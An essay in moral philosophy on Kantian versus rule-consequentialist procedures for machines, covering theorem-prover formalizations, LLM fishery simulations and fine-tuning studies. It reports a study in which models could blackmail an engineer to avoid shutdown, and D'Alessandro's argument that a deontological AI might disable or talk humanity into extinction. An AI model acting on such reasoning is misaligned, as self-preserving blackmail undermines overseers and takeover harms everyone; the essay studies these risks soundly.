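Allen Wood objects to Parfit's testing of principles on invented cases such as trolley problems, in which one can save several people from a runaway trolley by killing one. Wood thinks these cases encourage us to treat states of affairs as the main things that have value, and to ignore the rights and claims people have in real situations. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) points out that most philosophers who use such cases do so to argue against consequentialism. Susan Wolf complains that Parfit neglects actual consent, and he answers by accepting that people have rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent.

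Parfit accepts that he has thrown out part of Kant's view, but compares this to sailors jettisoning cargo to save the passengers and crew. The comparison is fair to his change from what one person could will to what everyone could will, which keeps Kant's hostility to making exceptions for oneself. It is less convincing for his addition of reasons to prefer some outcomes to others, which he uses to work out which acts are right. According to Walschots, Kant rejects that order of reasoning. Kant's formula doesn't lead to rule consequentialism without these added reasons.

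### Impartial reasons and players' payoffs

The addition also separates Parfit from Roemer. Parfit says that if people had only self-interested reasons, there would be no principles that everyone could rationally choose, and his argument would fail. Roemer's optimizer considers only her own payoff. To see what difference this makes in the common project, suppose A and B consider four principles about who should contribute.

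| Who contributes | A gets | B gets | Total | Who has both personal and impartial reasons to prefer that both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3.5 | −0.5 | 3 | – |
| Only A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| Only B | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | A and B |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |

If the best outcome is the one with the highest total, Parfit's argument excludes every principle except the one that both contribute. In each of the other rows, someone would do better if both contributed and also has impartial reasons to want this. B could rationally will that both contribute if she has sufficient reason to give A's payoff at least one-seventh of the weight of her own, because A's gain of 3.5 would then count for at least as much as her loss of 0.5. Parfit's argument therefore implies that B should contribute, while Kantian optimization implies that she should refuse.

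Parfit can use a weight of one-millionth, far less than one-seventh, because he imagines people choosing principles for all of humanity, not for a single pair. If B gave strangers only a millionth of the weight she gives herself, about 167,000 other pairs, each gaining 3 in total, would have to follow the same principle to make up for her loss of 0.5. For a principle that applied only to her and A, Parfit would have to rely on his more controversial claim that we always have sufficient reason to choose what is impartially best.

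On Roemer's lake, these differences matter much less, because a self-interested player and an impartial one would both choose 4.5 tokens. Parfit's argument supports Roemer's recommendation, though not his optimizer's reason for following it. Parfit's argument is also less exact, because he allows that everyone could rationally will principles that are only close to the best. He could accept a rule of 4 tokens, which costs each player only half a cent, while a Kantian optimizer has to choose 4.5.

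## Machines that test maxims and machines that maximize

On Roemer's lake, a Kantian optimizer has to put in 4.5 tokens, while a contradiction test also lets her put in 4. The two procedures therefore need different programs, and computer scientists have tried both. The contradiction test is a filter, which takes a maxim and returns "permitted" or "forbidden". Kantian optimization is a search, which takes the payoffs of a game and returns the action that would give the chooser the highest payoff if everyone took it.

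### One lake, two programs

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation that includes a lake suited to both programs. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month five fishers privately decide how much to catch, and the remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good. The simulation lasts 12 months.

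The search compares monthly targets by how much a fisher would catch in a year if all five tried to catch that amount every month, sharing whatever was left when there were too few fish.

| Monthly catch each fisher tries for (tons) | Each fisher's total for the year (tons) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 60 |
| 9 | 108 |
| 10 | 120 |
| 11 | 39 |
| 14 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 |

The program returns 10. If it can vary the catch and has the end date, it returns 10 tons a month for eleven months and 20 for the last, which empties the lake and gives each fisher 130 tons. Fish still alive after the twelfth month add nothing to the payoffs.

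The filter also needs the maxim to include a purpose. Suppose four fishers hold themselves to 9 tons a month, and the fifth plans to catch 14 in order to get more than 120 tons in the year. Her plan works, because the five catches total 50 tons a month and the lake refills every month, so she gets 168 tons. If all five followed her plan, each would get only 26 tons in the year, well short of 120, so the filter forbids her maxim.

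But suppose she catches 20 tons this month so that she has 20 tons to sell this month. If everyone did this, everyone would have 20 tons to sell and the lake would be empty. Universal adoption doesn't defeat her purpose, so there is no contradiction in conception on the practical reading. She could fail only the test for contradiction in the will, if an empty lake would leave people without something every agent needs. As with Roemer's tokens, the filter also lets a fisher with modest aims take less than the amount the search selects.

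Both programs need data on how fast fish breed. Someone also has to give the filter a maxim, including its purpose. The search also needs payoffs and a decision about which actions count as the same. An agent that had only the filter would still need a way to think of maxims and to choose among those that pass.

### Kant's formula in a theorem prover

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, wrote a filter of this kind. She started from dyadic deontic logic, which can express the statement that an act is obligatory in certain circumstances, and worked in Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can often find them. Following O'Neill, she represents a maxim M as a circumstance C, an act A and a goal G. Her definitions follow Korsgaard's practical reading:

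- A person wills M if she does A whenever C holds.
- M is effective for her if G comes about exactly when she wills M.
- M is not universalizable if it stops being effective for her when everyone wills it.

Singh then adds the formula of universal law as an axiom that prohibits any maxim that is not universalizable. At first this makes the logic inconsistent because of maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. She therefore restricts the axiom to exclude such maxims. The formalization adds about 100 lines of code to the existing logic.

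One of Singh's examples separates lies from jokes. A lie needs somebody to believe it to achieve its goal, while a joke does not. Singh supplies these definitions and one fact about the world, that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. Isabelle proves from these that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

Singh's other example is the murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Korsgaard argued that one may lie to him because he is hiding his own intentions, so the maxim is really to lie to a liar. Singh's system also classifies the lie as permissible, without relying on Korsgaard's argument. Singh gives the system several assumptions about what the murderer believes, but according to a comment in the code, they are too weak to produce a prohibition and the proof doesn't use them.

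Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, for example that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit natural acts such as killing. Her version passes all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passes two, and the logic without any added axiom passes none. These tests measure agreement with the philosophical literature, but they don't show how the program would handle a case that nobody had prepared for it. Singh gives the example of a military drone that might bomb a weapons factory beside a hospital. Before the filter can test the act, someone or something has to turn the situation into a maxim and decide whether to include the hospital.

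In *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021), Kim, Hooker and Donaldson state principles from deontological ethics in quantified modal logic, which can express what is possible as well as what is true. (John Hooker is not the rule consequentialist Brad Hooker.) Applying a principle to a machine's plan of action produces a test proposition, whose truth has to be checked by observation. Their *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) illustrates the method with a driver's plan. Surveys of what people believe or prefer can help to establish the facts, but they are not a basis for choosing the principles.

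Their generalization principle, a consistency test in the Kantian tradition, works alongside two other principles. The autonomy principle forbids plans that interfere with other people's ethical plans without their consent. The utilitarian principle then requires a plan to produce at least as much total expected welfare as any other plan that passes the first two tests. The plan to catch 14 tons while the others catch 9 would presumably fail the generalization test, so their machine would reject it before comparing welfare, even though the plan makes full use of the lake. Unlike Roemer's optimizer, the machine would count everyone's welfare when choosing among the remaining plans.

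*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents the most direct successor to Singh's system. Olson also adopts the practical reading but derives the contradiction from rules about willing and causation. One rule is that someone who wills a state of affairs does not will its opposite, and another is that someone who acts for a purpose takes the act to be a cause of that purpose.

His first proof concerns Karli, who makes a false promise to get money for travel. Olson supplies three facts:

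1. Someone else also wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay gets a person the money only if the lender believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

If everyone who wants travel money makes false promises, the other person makes one too. Nobody then believes promises, so Karli's promise cannot get her the money, but in acting on her maxim she wills that it does. Olson classifies this as a contradiction in conception. He also proves that it is wrong to murder a rival for a job, and that it is wrong to refuse all help to others in order to have more leisure. The last proof produces a contradiction in the will, because nobody can will anything without being alive, and nobody stays alive without some help.

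The third fact in the false promise proof is far too strong. It implies that a single false promise would destroy everyone's trust, but people break promises every day and lending continues. Olson recognizes that promising survives occasional failures and plans to add expressions for "few" and "most". Without them, his logic cannot handle the borrower who repays 64 per cent of the time. It would have similar trouble with the lake, where the stock survives if everyone takes 10 tons and collapses if everyone takes 11. A programmer would have to do that arithmetic separately and enter the result as a fact.

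The duty Olson derives from the proof about help is also odd. In his logic, an act is obligatory for a purpose if omitting it for that purpose is forbidden. Since Karli may not refuse all help for the sake of leisure, she must help someone for the sake of leisure. Kant would hardly have described the duty of beneficence this way.

Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims because people could use them to tailor a maxim until it passed. This would stop the borrower from passing with a maxim of lying only after dreaming of a heron, but the result can still depend on how someone describes the act. Olson concedes that the logic might permit Karli to murder her rival if her maxim were to "destroy a collection of cells".

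Both systems are more likely to permit a maxim when they lack relevant facts, because the program needs facts to derive a contradiction. A filter that lacks the fact that new fish come from the fish already in the lake will let everyone empty the lake in the first month, and more computing power won't change that.

### How hard it is to find the best common action

A search can fail even when all the facts are known. Istrate proved that finding the best common policy is NP-hard when players may randomize. His proof concerns deciding whether a symmetric two-player game has a common policy that gives each player at least a certain payoff r. No method can answer every question of this kind efficiently unless P = NP.

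The proof turns the clique problem into a game. A clique is a group of points in a network that are all joined to one another, and deciding whether a network contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard. In the game, each player picks a point. Both get 1 if a line joins their points and 0 otherwise, including when they pick the same point.

Suppose the network contains a clique of k points and both players choose at random among them. They pick different points with probability (k − 1)/k, which is also each player's expected payoff. For a triangle, this is 2/3. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) states that the players can reach (k − 1)/k only if the network contains a clique of k points. A program that could always find the best common policy quickly could therefore also find cliques quickly.

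The result concerns the worst case. The best policy in Roemer's dilemma, cooperating 64 per cent of the time, can be found with a few lines of algebra. Istrate also shows that the problem is easy in symmetric coordination games, where a single action is always at least as good as randomizing. But in a large game with no helpful structure, a machine may have to use a policy that is good but not optimal, which Roemer's rule doesn't allow.

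Filters also have a computational problem. Olson's logic permits a maxim if no contradiction follows from willing it as a law, but no program can determine whether a contradiction follows for every set of sentences in first-order logic. A theorem prover that runs for an hour without finding a contradiction hasn't shown that there is none. In practice, though, a filter only has to test the maxim it is given, whereas the search has to find one better than every alternative.

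### The fishery with language models

Researchers who work with language models usually skip both the logic and the optimization and put the idea of universal adoption into a prompt. Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim with fifteen models, using five copies of the same model at a time. In the lake scenario, the agents chose their catches in private, saw what everyone had taken, and then talked. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a river polluted by factories, used the same mathematics. The best model, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, while many smaller models exhausted it in the first month.

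The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory: "if everyone takes more than f(t), the shared resources will decrease next month". The simulation calculated f(t), the sustainable threshold, for the agents. Excluding two cases that had already reached the maximum, the added sentence lengthened survival by 4 months on average and raised an agent's total catch by 29 units. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes this as prompting models to ask the Kantian question of what would happen if everybody did that.

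The sentence states a fact about universal adoption that either program could use, and it gives the agent a number that it would otherwise have to calculate. It doesn't require the agent to consider what it can will, or even what it would like everyone to do. Piatti and colleagues suspected that most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches. In separate tests, models that were better at calculating the threshold also tended to survive longer. The sentence may therefore have helped mainly because the agents no longer had to do the calculation themselves.

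*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) supports this suspicion. It repeated the fishery experiment with three runs for each setting and added newer models. The table shows each agent's total catch in tons, out of a possible 120 at the sustainable rate.

| Model | Months survived, without and with the sentence | Catch, without and with the sentence |
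|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 and 1 | 33 and 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 and 6.7 | 27 and 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 and 12 | 23 and 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 and 12 | 20 and 120 |
| GPT-4o | 12 and 12 | 71 and 116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 and 12 | 119 and 120 |

The sentence helped several weaker models sustain the fish stock and made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3, which was already fishing at the best rate. GPT-4o sustained the stock without the sentence but caught only about 6 tons a month, and with it caught nearly 10. If the sentence had worked by making agents more scrupulous, we would not expect GPT-4o to catch more. Both amounts pass a contradiction test, but a search for the best amount returns 10. The agents moved towards the Kantian optimizer's answer, but the sentence already included the limit. An experiment that gave them the same number without mentioning "everyone" would show how much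 the universalizing adds.

A selfish agent fishing the lake also has reason to stop at 10 tons a month if it looks far enough ahead. If the other four kept taking 10 tons and it took 11, the stock would run out in the sixth month, and it would end the year with a little over 60 tons instead of 120. A model's restraint alone therefore doesn't show that it universalizes. A selfish newcomer does more damage when it doesn't know the group's habits. Piatti and colleagues added such an agent to four copies of GPT-4o that had been cooperating, and told it to maximize its own profit. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average catch nearly halved.

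Curvo and colleagues also replaced the lake with a shared house where the agents had to remove rubbish, but kept the mathematics the same. Most of the models that had ruined the lake now kept the house habitable. Llama-3-8B lasted two months at the lake and all 12 in the house. A filter or a search would give the same answer to the same inputs, so these models were probably relying on habits they associate with housework. Some of them discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake.

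Research on models and cooperation has since turned to other questions. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the GovSim fishery with newer models, including GPT-4.1, to study how relationships between agents affect the group. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) measures universalizability in four models, but as consistency, meaning that a model applies its principles the same way across contexts. This is a weaker requirement than Kant's or Roemer's, because a model that took all the fish from every lake would still meet it.

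*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) puts models in a game about climate change, in which a group has to contribute enough to avert a collective loss. Some of the other players follow scripts that make any contribution a waste of money. The best reply is to contribute nothing, but no model does so. This alone would fit Kantian optimization, which takes no account of what the others are doing. But two of the models go on contributing after the outcome is settled. If everyone did that, everyone would lose money for nothing, so a Kantian optimizer would stop. These two models seem to have a fixed habit of contributing.

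### Training a model on Homo moralis payoffs

One can train a model on the answers the search gives instead of prompting it to universalize. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They used Alger and Weibull's Homo moralis, an agent who gives weight κ to what she would get if the other player acted as she does.

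Before training, GPT-4o cooperated about 97 per cent of the time as the first player in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, compared with 30 per cent for human subjects in an earlier experiment. It hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs. The researchers fitted a model of preferences to its choices and estimated κ at 0.05, below the human figure of 0.10. A strong dislike of getting more than the other player explained its cooperation better. Prompting it to balance self-interest with Kantian universalizability did not make its choices follow the payoffs reliably. Two of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in this game.

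The researchers then wrote 400 training examples for the moral agent, with κ set at one half. Each gave the payoffs of a sequential dilemma, the calculation and the best strategy. They trained a second, purely selfish agent in the same way with κ at zero. After training, the estimated κ was 0.41 for the moral agent and 0.17 for the selfish one.

One of the test games, in which each player is equally likely to move first or second, shows the effect of the search. In most versions, both players do best under a common strategy of cooperating in either role, and the moral agent always did so. In one version, mutual cooperation pays each player 45, while a player who exploits a cooperator gets 90 and leaves the victim with 10. If both players cooperate when they move first and defect when they move second, each can expect more, (90 + 10)/2 = 50. In this version the moral agent answered cooperation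 with cooperation only 32 per cent of the time, although a contradiction test would have let it go on cooperating.

The agent's training generalized less well to games it hadn't trained on. In one ultimatum game, the responder could accept 15 points out of 100 or leave both players with 10. Homo moralis would accept, because 15 is more than 10 and it would lose nothing if everyone did the same. The moral agent accepted 2 per cent of the time. It also always proposed an equal split, although Lu and colleagues say a Kantian proposer offers an unequal one. In the fitted model, it still had a considerable dislike of getting more than others, which was absent from the training examples. Outside the dilemma, it behaved more like someone who cares about fairness than like someone who universalizes.

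Lu and colleagues also asked the agents about self-driving cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more pedestrians. The moral agent rated its willingness to buy one at 66 out of 100 when the other passenger was a relative and 67 when it was a coworker. The selfish agent's ratings were 20 and 87.5. The researchers credit the moral agent with applying a consistent Kantian rule, but untrained GPT-4o had already given ratings of 66 and 71, so the training made little difference.

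In their last experiment, pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make. Two Nash optimizers would each charge 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other encouraged the agents to explore and to undercut their rival. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds.

| Pair of agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging competition |
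|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Lu and colleagues consider the moral agents' low prices consistent with a Kantian preference for outcomes that could be universalized. But under Roemer's definition, a Kantian firm would charge the price that earns it the most if both firms charge it, which is 1.93, the monopoly price. With κ at one half, as in the training examples, the formula for Homo moralis gives a price of about 1.71, and no value of κ between 0 and 1 gives a price below 1.47. The moral agents charged less than the formula predicts under both prompts, so they were not applying Homo moralis to prices, whatever they learned from the 400 dilemmas.

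One could defend the low prices as moral because they benefit customers. A rule utilitarian who gave customers' welfare the same weight as profits would want both firms to charge close to 1, the cost of making the product. Kantian optimizers running the two firms would ignore customers' welfare, because customers are not players in the pricing game and the firms consider only their own profits.

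## What the label changes in a machine's ethics

A firm could truthfully advertise its pricing agent as a Kantian optimizer while the agent charged the monopoly price. Customers would probably feel misled, because most people associate Kant with honesty and respect for persons. Calling the agent a rule consequentialist would also mislead them, because they would expect it to take their welfare into account.

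### Fixed limits and safety

Someone who buys a Kantian machine may expect it never to lie and never to use people merely as means. Kantian optimization guarantees neither. Suppose two delivery companies use software agents to tell a dock manager how urgent their parcels are. If both agents report honestly, the urgent parcels come off first and each company gains 10, but if both exaggerate, each gains 8. An honest agent has to check its parcels, which costs its company t. A Kantian optimizer compares 10 − t with 8, so it reports honestly if t is below 2 and exaggerates if t is above 2. The dock manager isn't a player, so her interest in hearing the truth doesn't affect the choice.

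The verdict of a contradiction test also depends on the agent's purpose. On the practical reading, the test forbids exaggerating to get ahead of the other company but permits exaggerating to avoid the work of checking. A company that wants a machine never to lie would do better to write that rule down than to rely on either procedure.

Brad Hooker's code comes closer to what the buyer expected, because an agent that adopted its rule against lying wouldn't recalculate whenever checking became more expensive. Harsanyi's version gives the buyer less security, because his rules can specify different conduct for different values of t.

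Even firm moral limits may not make a powerful machine safe. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) distinguishes a morally aligned AI, which mostly follows rules that can plausibly be called moral, from a safe one, which doesn't unduly harm or endanger people. Where the two aims conflict, he would usually put safety first, partly because human extinction is irreversible and we can't be certain that a machine has the right morals. He grants that deontology looks safer than its rivals because many versions of it strongly prohibit harm, but he argues that those prohibitions could lead an AI to conclude that humanity should die out.

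Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for giving someone an equal benefit. Having a child brings about both harm and benefit. Suppose a typical life contains 100 units of benefit and 40 of harm. If harm counts three times as much as benefit, the result is 100 − 120 = −20, and having children looks wrong. If harm counts only twice as much, the result is 20, and having children looks permissible. D'Alessandro considers giving harm less weight to avoid the first result, but he points out that the theory then starts to look like consequentialism.

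An AI that thought procreation was wrong might just refuse to help with it. D'Alessandro replies that people would probably replace a machine that kept refusing. The machine might also foresee that people would use it, or a modified version of it, to help create vast numbers of new people, for instance by settling other planets. If it wanted to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, it might disable humanity now. If it was unwilling to do any wrong along the way, it might instead persuade influential people that the human race should end.

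An absolute ban on causing deaths wouldn't easily solve the problem. Almost every act has some chance of causing a death, so a ban on all such risk would stop the machine from acting. A ban on risks above a certain level would let it act, but if every option exceeded that level, the machine would have no reason under the ban to prefer a thousand deaths to extinction. Some deontologists deny that numbers matter in such a choice, or would settle it with a weighted coin. D'Alessandro calculates that when the alternative is losing half the population, such a coin still leaves a one-in-three chance of extinction.

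D'Alessandro's argument is a good reason not to assume that a machine is safe because its ethics are called "deontological", but we can learn less from it about the label "Kantian". He concentrates on theories that compare harms with benefits, require consent or refuse to add up harms, rather than on the formula of universal law. An exceptionless duty not to kill would rule out a massacre, though not a campaign of persuasion. D'Alessandro suggests that a Kantian machine might allow exceptions even to this duty, because Korsgaard allows special principles for dealing with evil, and the machine might see people who planned to create new lives as evil. This stretches Korsgaard's view a long way, since her example is a lie told to a murderer. A Kantian optimizer would give harm extra weight only if a designer wrote that into its payoffs.

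According to a related argument, deontologists should do as little as possible because almost everything we do affects who will be born and what they will suffer. D'Alessandro endorses Unruh's (2023) reply that when an act raises nobody's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. In response to comments on an earlier draft, he agreed that powerful AI may exploit the wording of its rules in unpredictable ways. Another proposal was to build AI around respect for people's boundaries, which he compared to libertarian deontology, a family of theories based on self-ownership. In the article he accepts that these theories may avoid some of the dangers, but he doubts that they can easily deal with a hobbyist who engineers a deadly virus in his garage.

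### Whose payoff the machine universalizes

Roemer takes people's preferences as given, but a designer has to write a machine's payoffs. Suppose many patients use the same booking assistant, which can hold one, two or three appointments for each user and release the spare ones late. One spare appointment is useful, but two overload the clinic. The operator earns a fee of 1 for every appointment held, and patients without an assistant wait longer. The table shows the effects per user if every assistant holds the same number of appointments.

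| Appointments held | User | Operator | Other patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | −7 | 0 |

An assistant holds two appointments if it universalizes its user's interest, three if it universalizes the operator's, and one if it counts everyone's. All three versions consider what would happen if every assistant did the same, so a manufacturer could call any of them Kantian without saying whose interest it serves.

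"Rule consequentialist" is the more informative label here because, in Hooker's or Harsanyi's sense, it applies only to the assistant that counts everyone. From the label, a regulator can rule out a machine that serves only its operator, but can't tell whether patients who are badly off get extra weight.

Kant's own test wouldn't settle this choice for the designer, since on the practical reading it permits holding three appointments to earn the operator a larger fee. The designer would need another principle, such as the formula of humanity, to protect the patients who wait longer as a result.

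The designer also has to decide how much weight to give universal adoption. D'Alessandro says an AI would not count as morally aligned if it gave moral permissibility a weight of 0.2 and efficient use of resources a weight of 0.8. The same criticism would apply to an assistant modelled on Homo moralis with κ at 0.2, although its maker could truthfully say that it universalizes to some degree.

### When others don't follow the rule

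A rule that would have the best results if everyone followed it can do serious harm when others don't. Philosophers call this the ideal-world objection to rule consequentialism. Hooker illustrates it with ten people who have fallen off a ship while ten others stand on deck with lifejackets.

Ten rescue drones could take the place of the people on deck. Each survivor adds 1 to every drone's payoff, and each jacket a drone drops takes 0.1 off its own payoff for battery power. If every drone drops one jacket, all ten people survive and each drone gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. If every drone drops two, the same people survive but each drone gets 9.8. A Kantian optimizer therefore drops one. A rule utilitarian who assumes full compliance chooses the same rule, because it saves everyone with the least battery power.

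If nine of the drones break down and the last one still follows the rule that both theories recommend, dropping a single jacket, nine people drown and its payoff is 0.9. If it dropped ten jackets instead, everyone would survive and its payoff would be 10 − 1 = 9.

Hooker can reply that his code includes a rule about preventing disasters, which would require the working drone to keep dropping jackets. He can also appeal to his assumption of 90 per cent acceptance. With nine drones working, the rule "drop one jacket" leaves one person in the water. The rule "drop one, then another if anyone is still in the water" saves all ten, although it wastes a few jackets. If all ten drones work, the two rules have the same results, so a test that assumes full compliance gives no reason to prefer the second.

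Harsanyi would take the broken drones' behaviour as fixed and choose the best strategy for the one that still works, which is to drop ten jackets. This gives the right answer as long as the drone knows the others have failed.

Roemer can reply that Kantian optimization depends on trust. Once the drone learned that it couldn't rely on the others, it would switch to Nash optimization and drop ten jackets. But then the switch, rather than the Kantian part of the theory, saves the nine people, and a designer has to decide how much evidence should trigger the switch.

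A partial universalizer, which gives universal adoption a weight of κ, doesn't need a switch. After the first jacket, each further jacket saves one more person in reality but nobody in the imagined case where all ten drones act alike, so it changes the drone's payoff by

(1 − κ) − 0.1 = 0.9 − κ.

The drone therefore drops all ten unless κ is above 0.9.

Someone who uses Kant's test can include other people's failures in the maxim: "When other rescuers fail, I will drop as many jackets as it takes to save everyone." This maxim passes, but so does the maxim of dropping one jacket to do one's share. To show that the drone *must* drop the other nine, a Kantian would have to appeal to the duty to help others, and Kant leaves people some choice about how they fulfil it. Whichever label the designer prefers, it is safest to write a rule for what to do when other rescuers fail.

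### Kantian agents and Kantian standards

Some philosophers would refuse to call any programmed machine Kantian. In *Autonomous Reboot*, White describes a dilemma that Ryan Tonkens posed in 2009. A Kantian moral agent has to be rational and free. A machine whose program determines everything it does isn't free, and Tonkens calls the idea of such an ethical robot "anti-Kantian". If engineers built a free machine, it could act wrongly, which is what they want to prevent. Tonkens thinks they would also violate Kant's ethics by making it, because they would be treating a moral agent merely as a means.

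This objection has less force against rule consequentialism, because an act can accord with the best code whether or not the agent was free to break it. According to Sanwoolu (2025), Talbot and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't hold AI to deontological standards, since deontology requires moral agency and consequentialism doesn't. Hooker's theory doesn't fit this contrast perfectly, because he cares about people's motives as well as their acts. But a designer could still ask which rules would have the best results if machines followed them.

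Sanwoolu agrees that machines can't be Kantian agents but denies that they need to be. We can judge whether banking software has worked correctly without praising or blaming it. In the same way, a machine could form maxims and test them with the formula of universal law without having a will of its own.

The problem Anscombe raised, of deciding which facts belong in a maxim, remains. Sanwoolu says that people use practical judgement for this, and that transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can do the equivalent for machines. Transformers would then do the step that Singh's theorem prover left to a human. This would also create a new risk, because a model that writes its own maxims could tailor them until they passed the test.

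Sanwoolu uses only the formula of universal law because Kant's other formulas require more of the agent's will. Leaving them out should do no harm if all the formulas lead to the same verdicts, as Kant believed. If they don't, the machine may let its operator use people in ways that the formula of humanity forbids, such as making other patients wait for the sake of a fee.

White, by contrast, argues that Kant's ethics requires engineers to create fully autonomous machines, and that people should give rights to the appropriate kinds of machine. Until such machines exist, Sanwoolu's position is easier to apply.

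The label does not change how many appointments a booking assistant holds. It matters more after something goes wrong, because people who think of the assistant as a Kantian agent may blame it for its designer's choices. A company could avoid this confusion by saying that its assistant follows a Kantian standard rather than that it is a Kantian agent.

### Training a model on reasons

Developers train language models partly on written explanations of how they should behave, so a label could also influence the machine's conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such training on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

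They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A larger set of such examples, about 85 million tokens (words or parts of words), cut the rate of misbehaviour to about 1 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues matched this with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These conversations also led to better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how it should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19 per cent.

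These experiments don't isolate the effect of reasons. The researchers got examples with more ethical reasoning by telling the model that generated the examples to be open, oppose deception and respect established rules, so the examples may also have differed in other ways.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated reasons from conduct more cleanly. They trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to a concern for affordability, and the other's to a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies identically on the preferences themselves. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

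In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared five rules alone, with explanations, and with detailed sub-rules. Both additions improved the models' behaviour in unfamiliar situations. One model had distorted its rules to justify harmful actions 20 per cent of the time, which fell to 2 per cent with explanations and 12 per cent with sub-rules.

Good results in one setting often don't carry over to others. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The moral agent that Lu and colleagues trained on dilemmas had a similar problem when it had to set prices.

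The cheese experiment makes it reasonable to infer, but does not establish, that the stated rationale could affect how a universalizing machine behaves in new cases. Suppose two models learn from the same examples to take 10 tons of fish a month. One learns that this amount brings a fisher the most if everyone takes it, and the other that it is best for everybody affected. If they later had to set prices, the first might charge the monopoly price and the second a price close to cost. Neither Kutasov and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared Kantian with rule consequentialist reasons, so someone would have to test this. The word "Kantian" might itself have an effect, because a model's training texts contain so much about Kant's strictness on lying.

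### Cases that separate the procedures

An evaluator can't find out which procedure a model follows just by asking it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model's answers could differ depending on whether they asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

A better method is to change one feature of a case at a time and see whether the choice changes. Suppose the booking assistant may hold one appointment or two, with the payoffs in the earlier table.

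| Case | Contradiction test | Kantian optimizer for the user | Rule utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs; the second appointment is a backup | Permits one or two | Two | One |
| Users gain 6.1 instead of 5 if all assistants hold one | Permits one or two | One | One |
| Other patients lose nothing if all assistants hold two | Permits one or two | Two | Two |
| The second appointment is for getting ahead of other users | Permits only one | Two | One |

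Only the optimizer changes its choice when users' own gains rise slightly. Only the rule utilitarian responds to the effect on other patients, and only the contradiction test is affected by the new purpose.

The evaluator also has to rule out ordinary self-interest. In the case where users gain 6.1 if all assistants hold one, she could add that a user gains 8 if only that user's assistant holds two, and 3 if only that user's assistant holds one. A Nash optimizer then holds two whatever it expects the others to do, while a Kantian optimizer holds one. She should state that the choice won't be repeated, because a selfish agent that looks ahead may also show restraint if it is.

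She could test for a fixed limit on lying by going back to the loading dock and raising the cost of checking the parcels. A Kantian optimizer starts to exaggerate once the cost passes 2, but a machine that has adopted Hooker's code stays honest at 3 or at 30, unless the truth would lead to a disaster. She could then set the cost at 1 and tell the machine that the other company's agent always exaggerates. A machine that only compares common actions would keep reporting honestly, whereas one that followed Roemer's condition of trust might stop.
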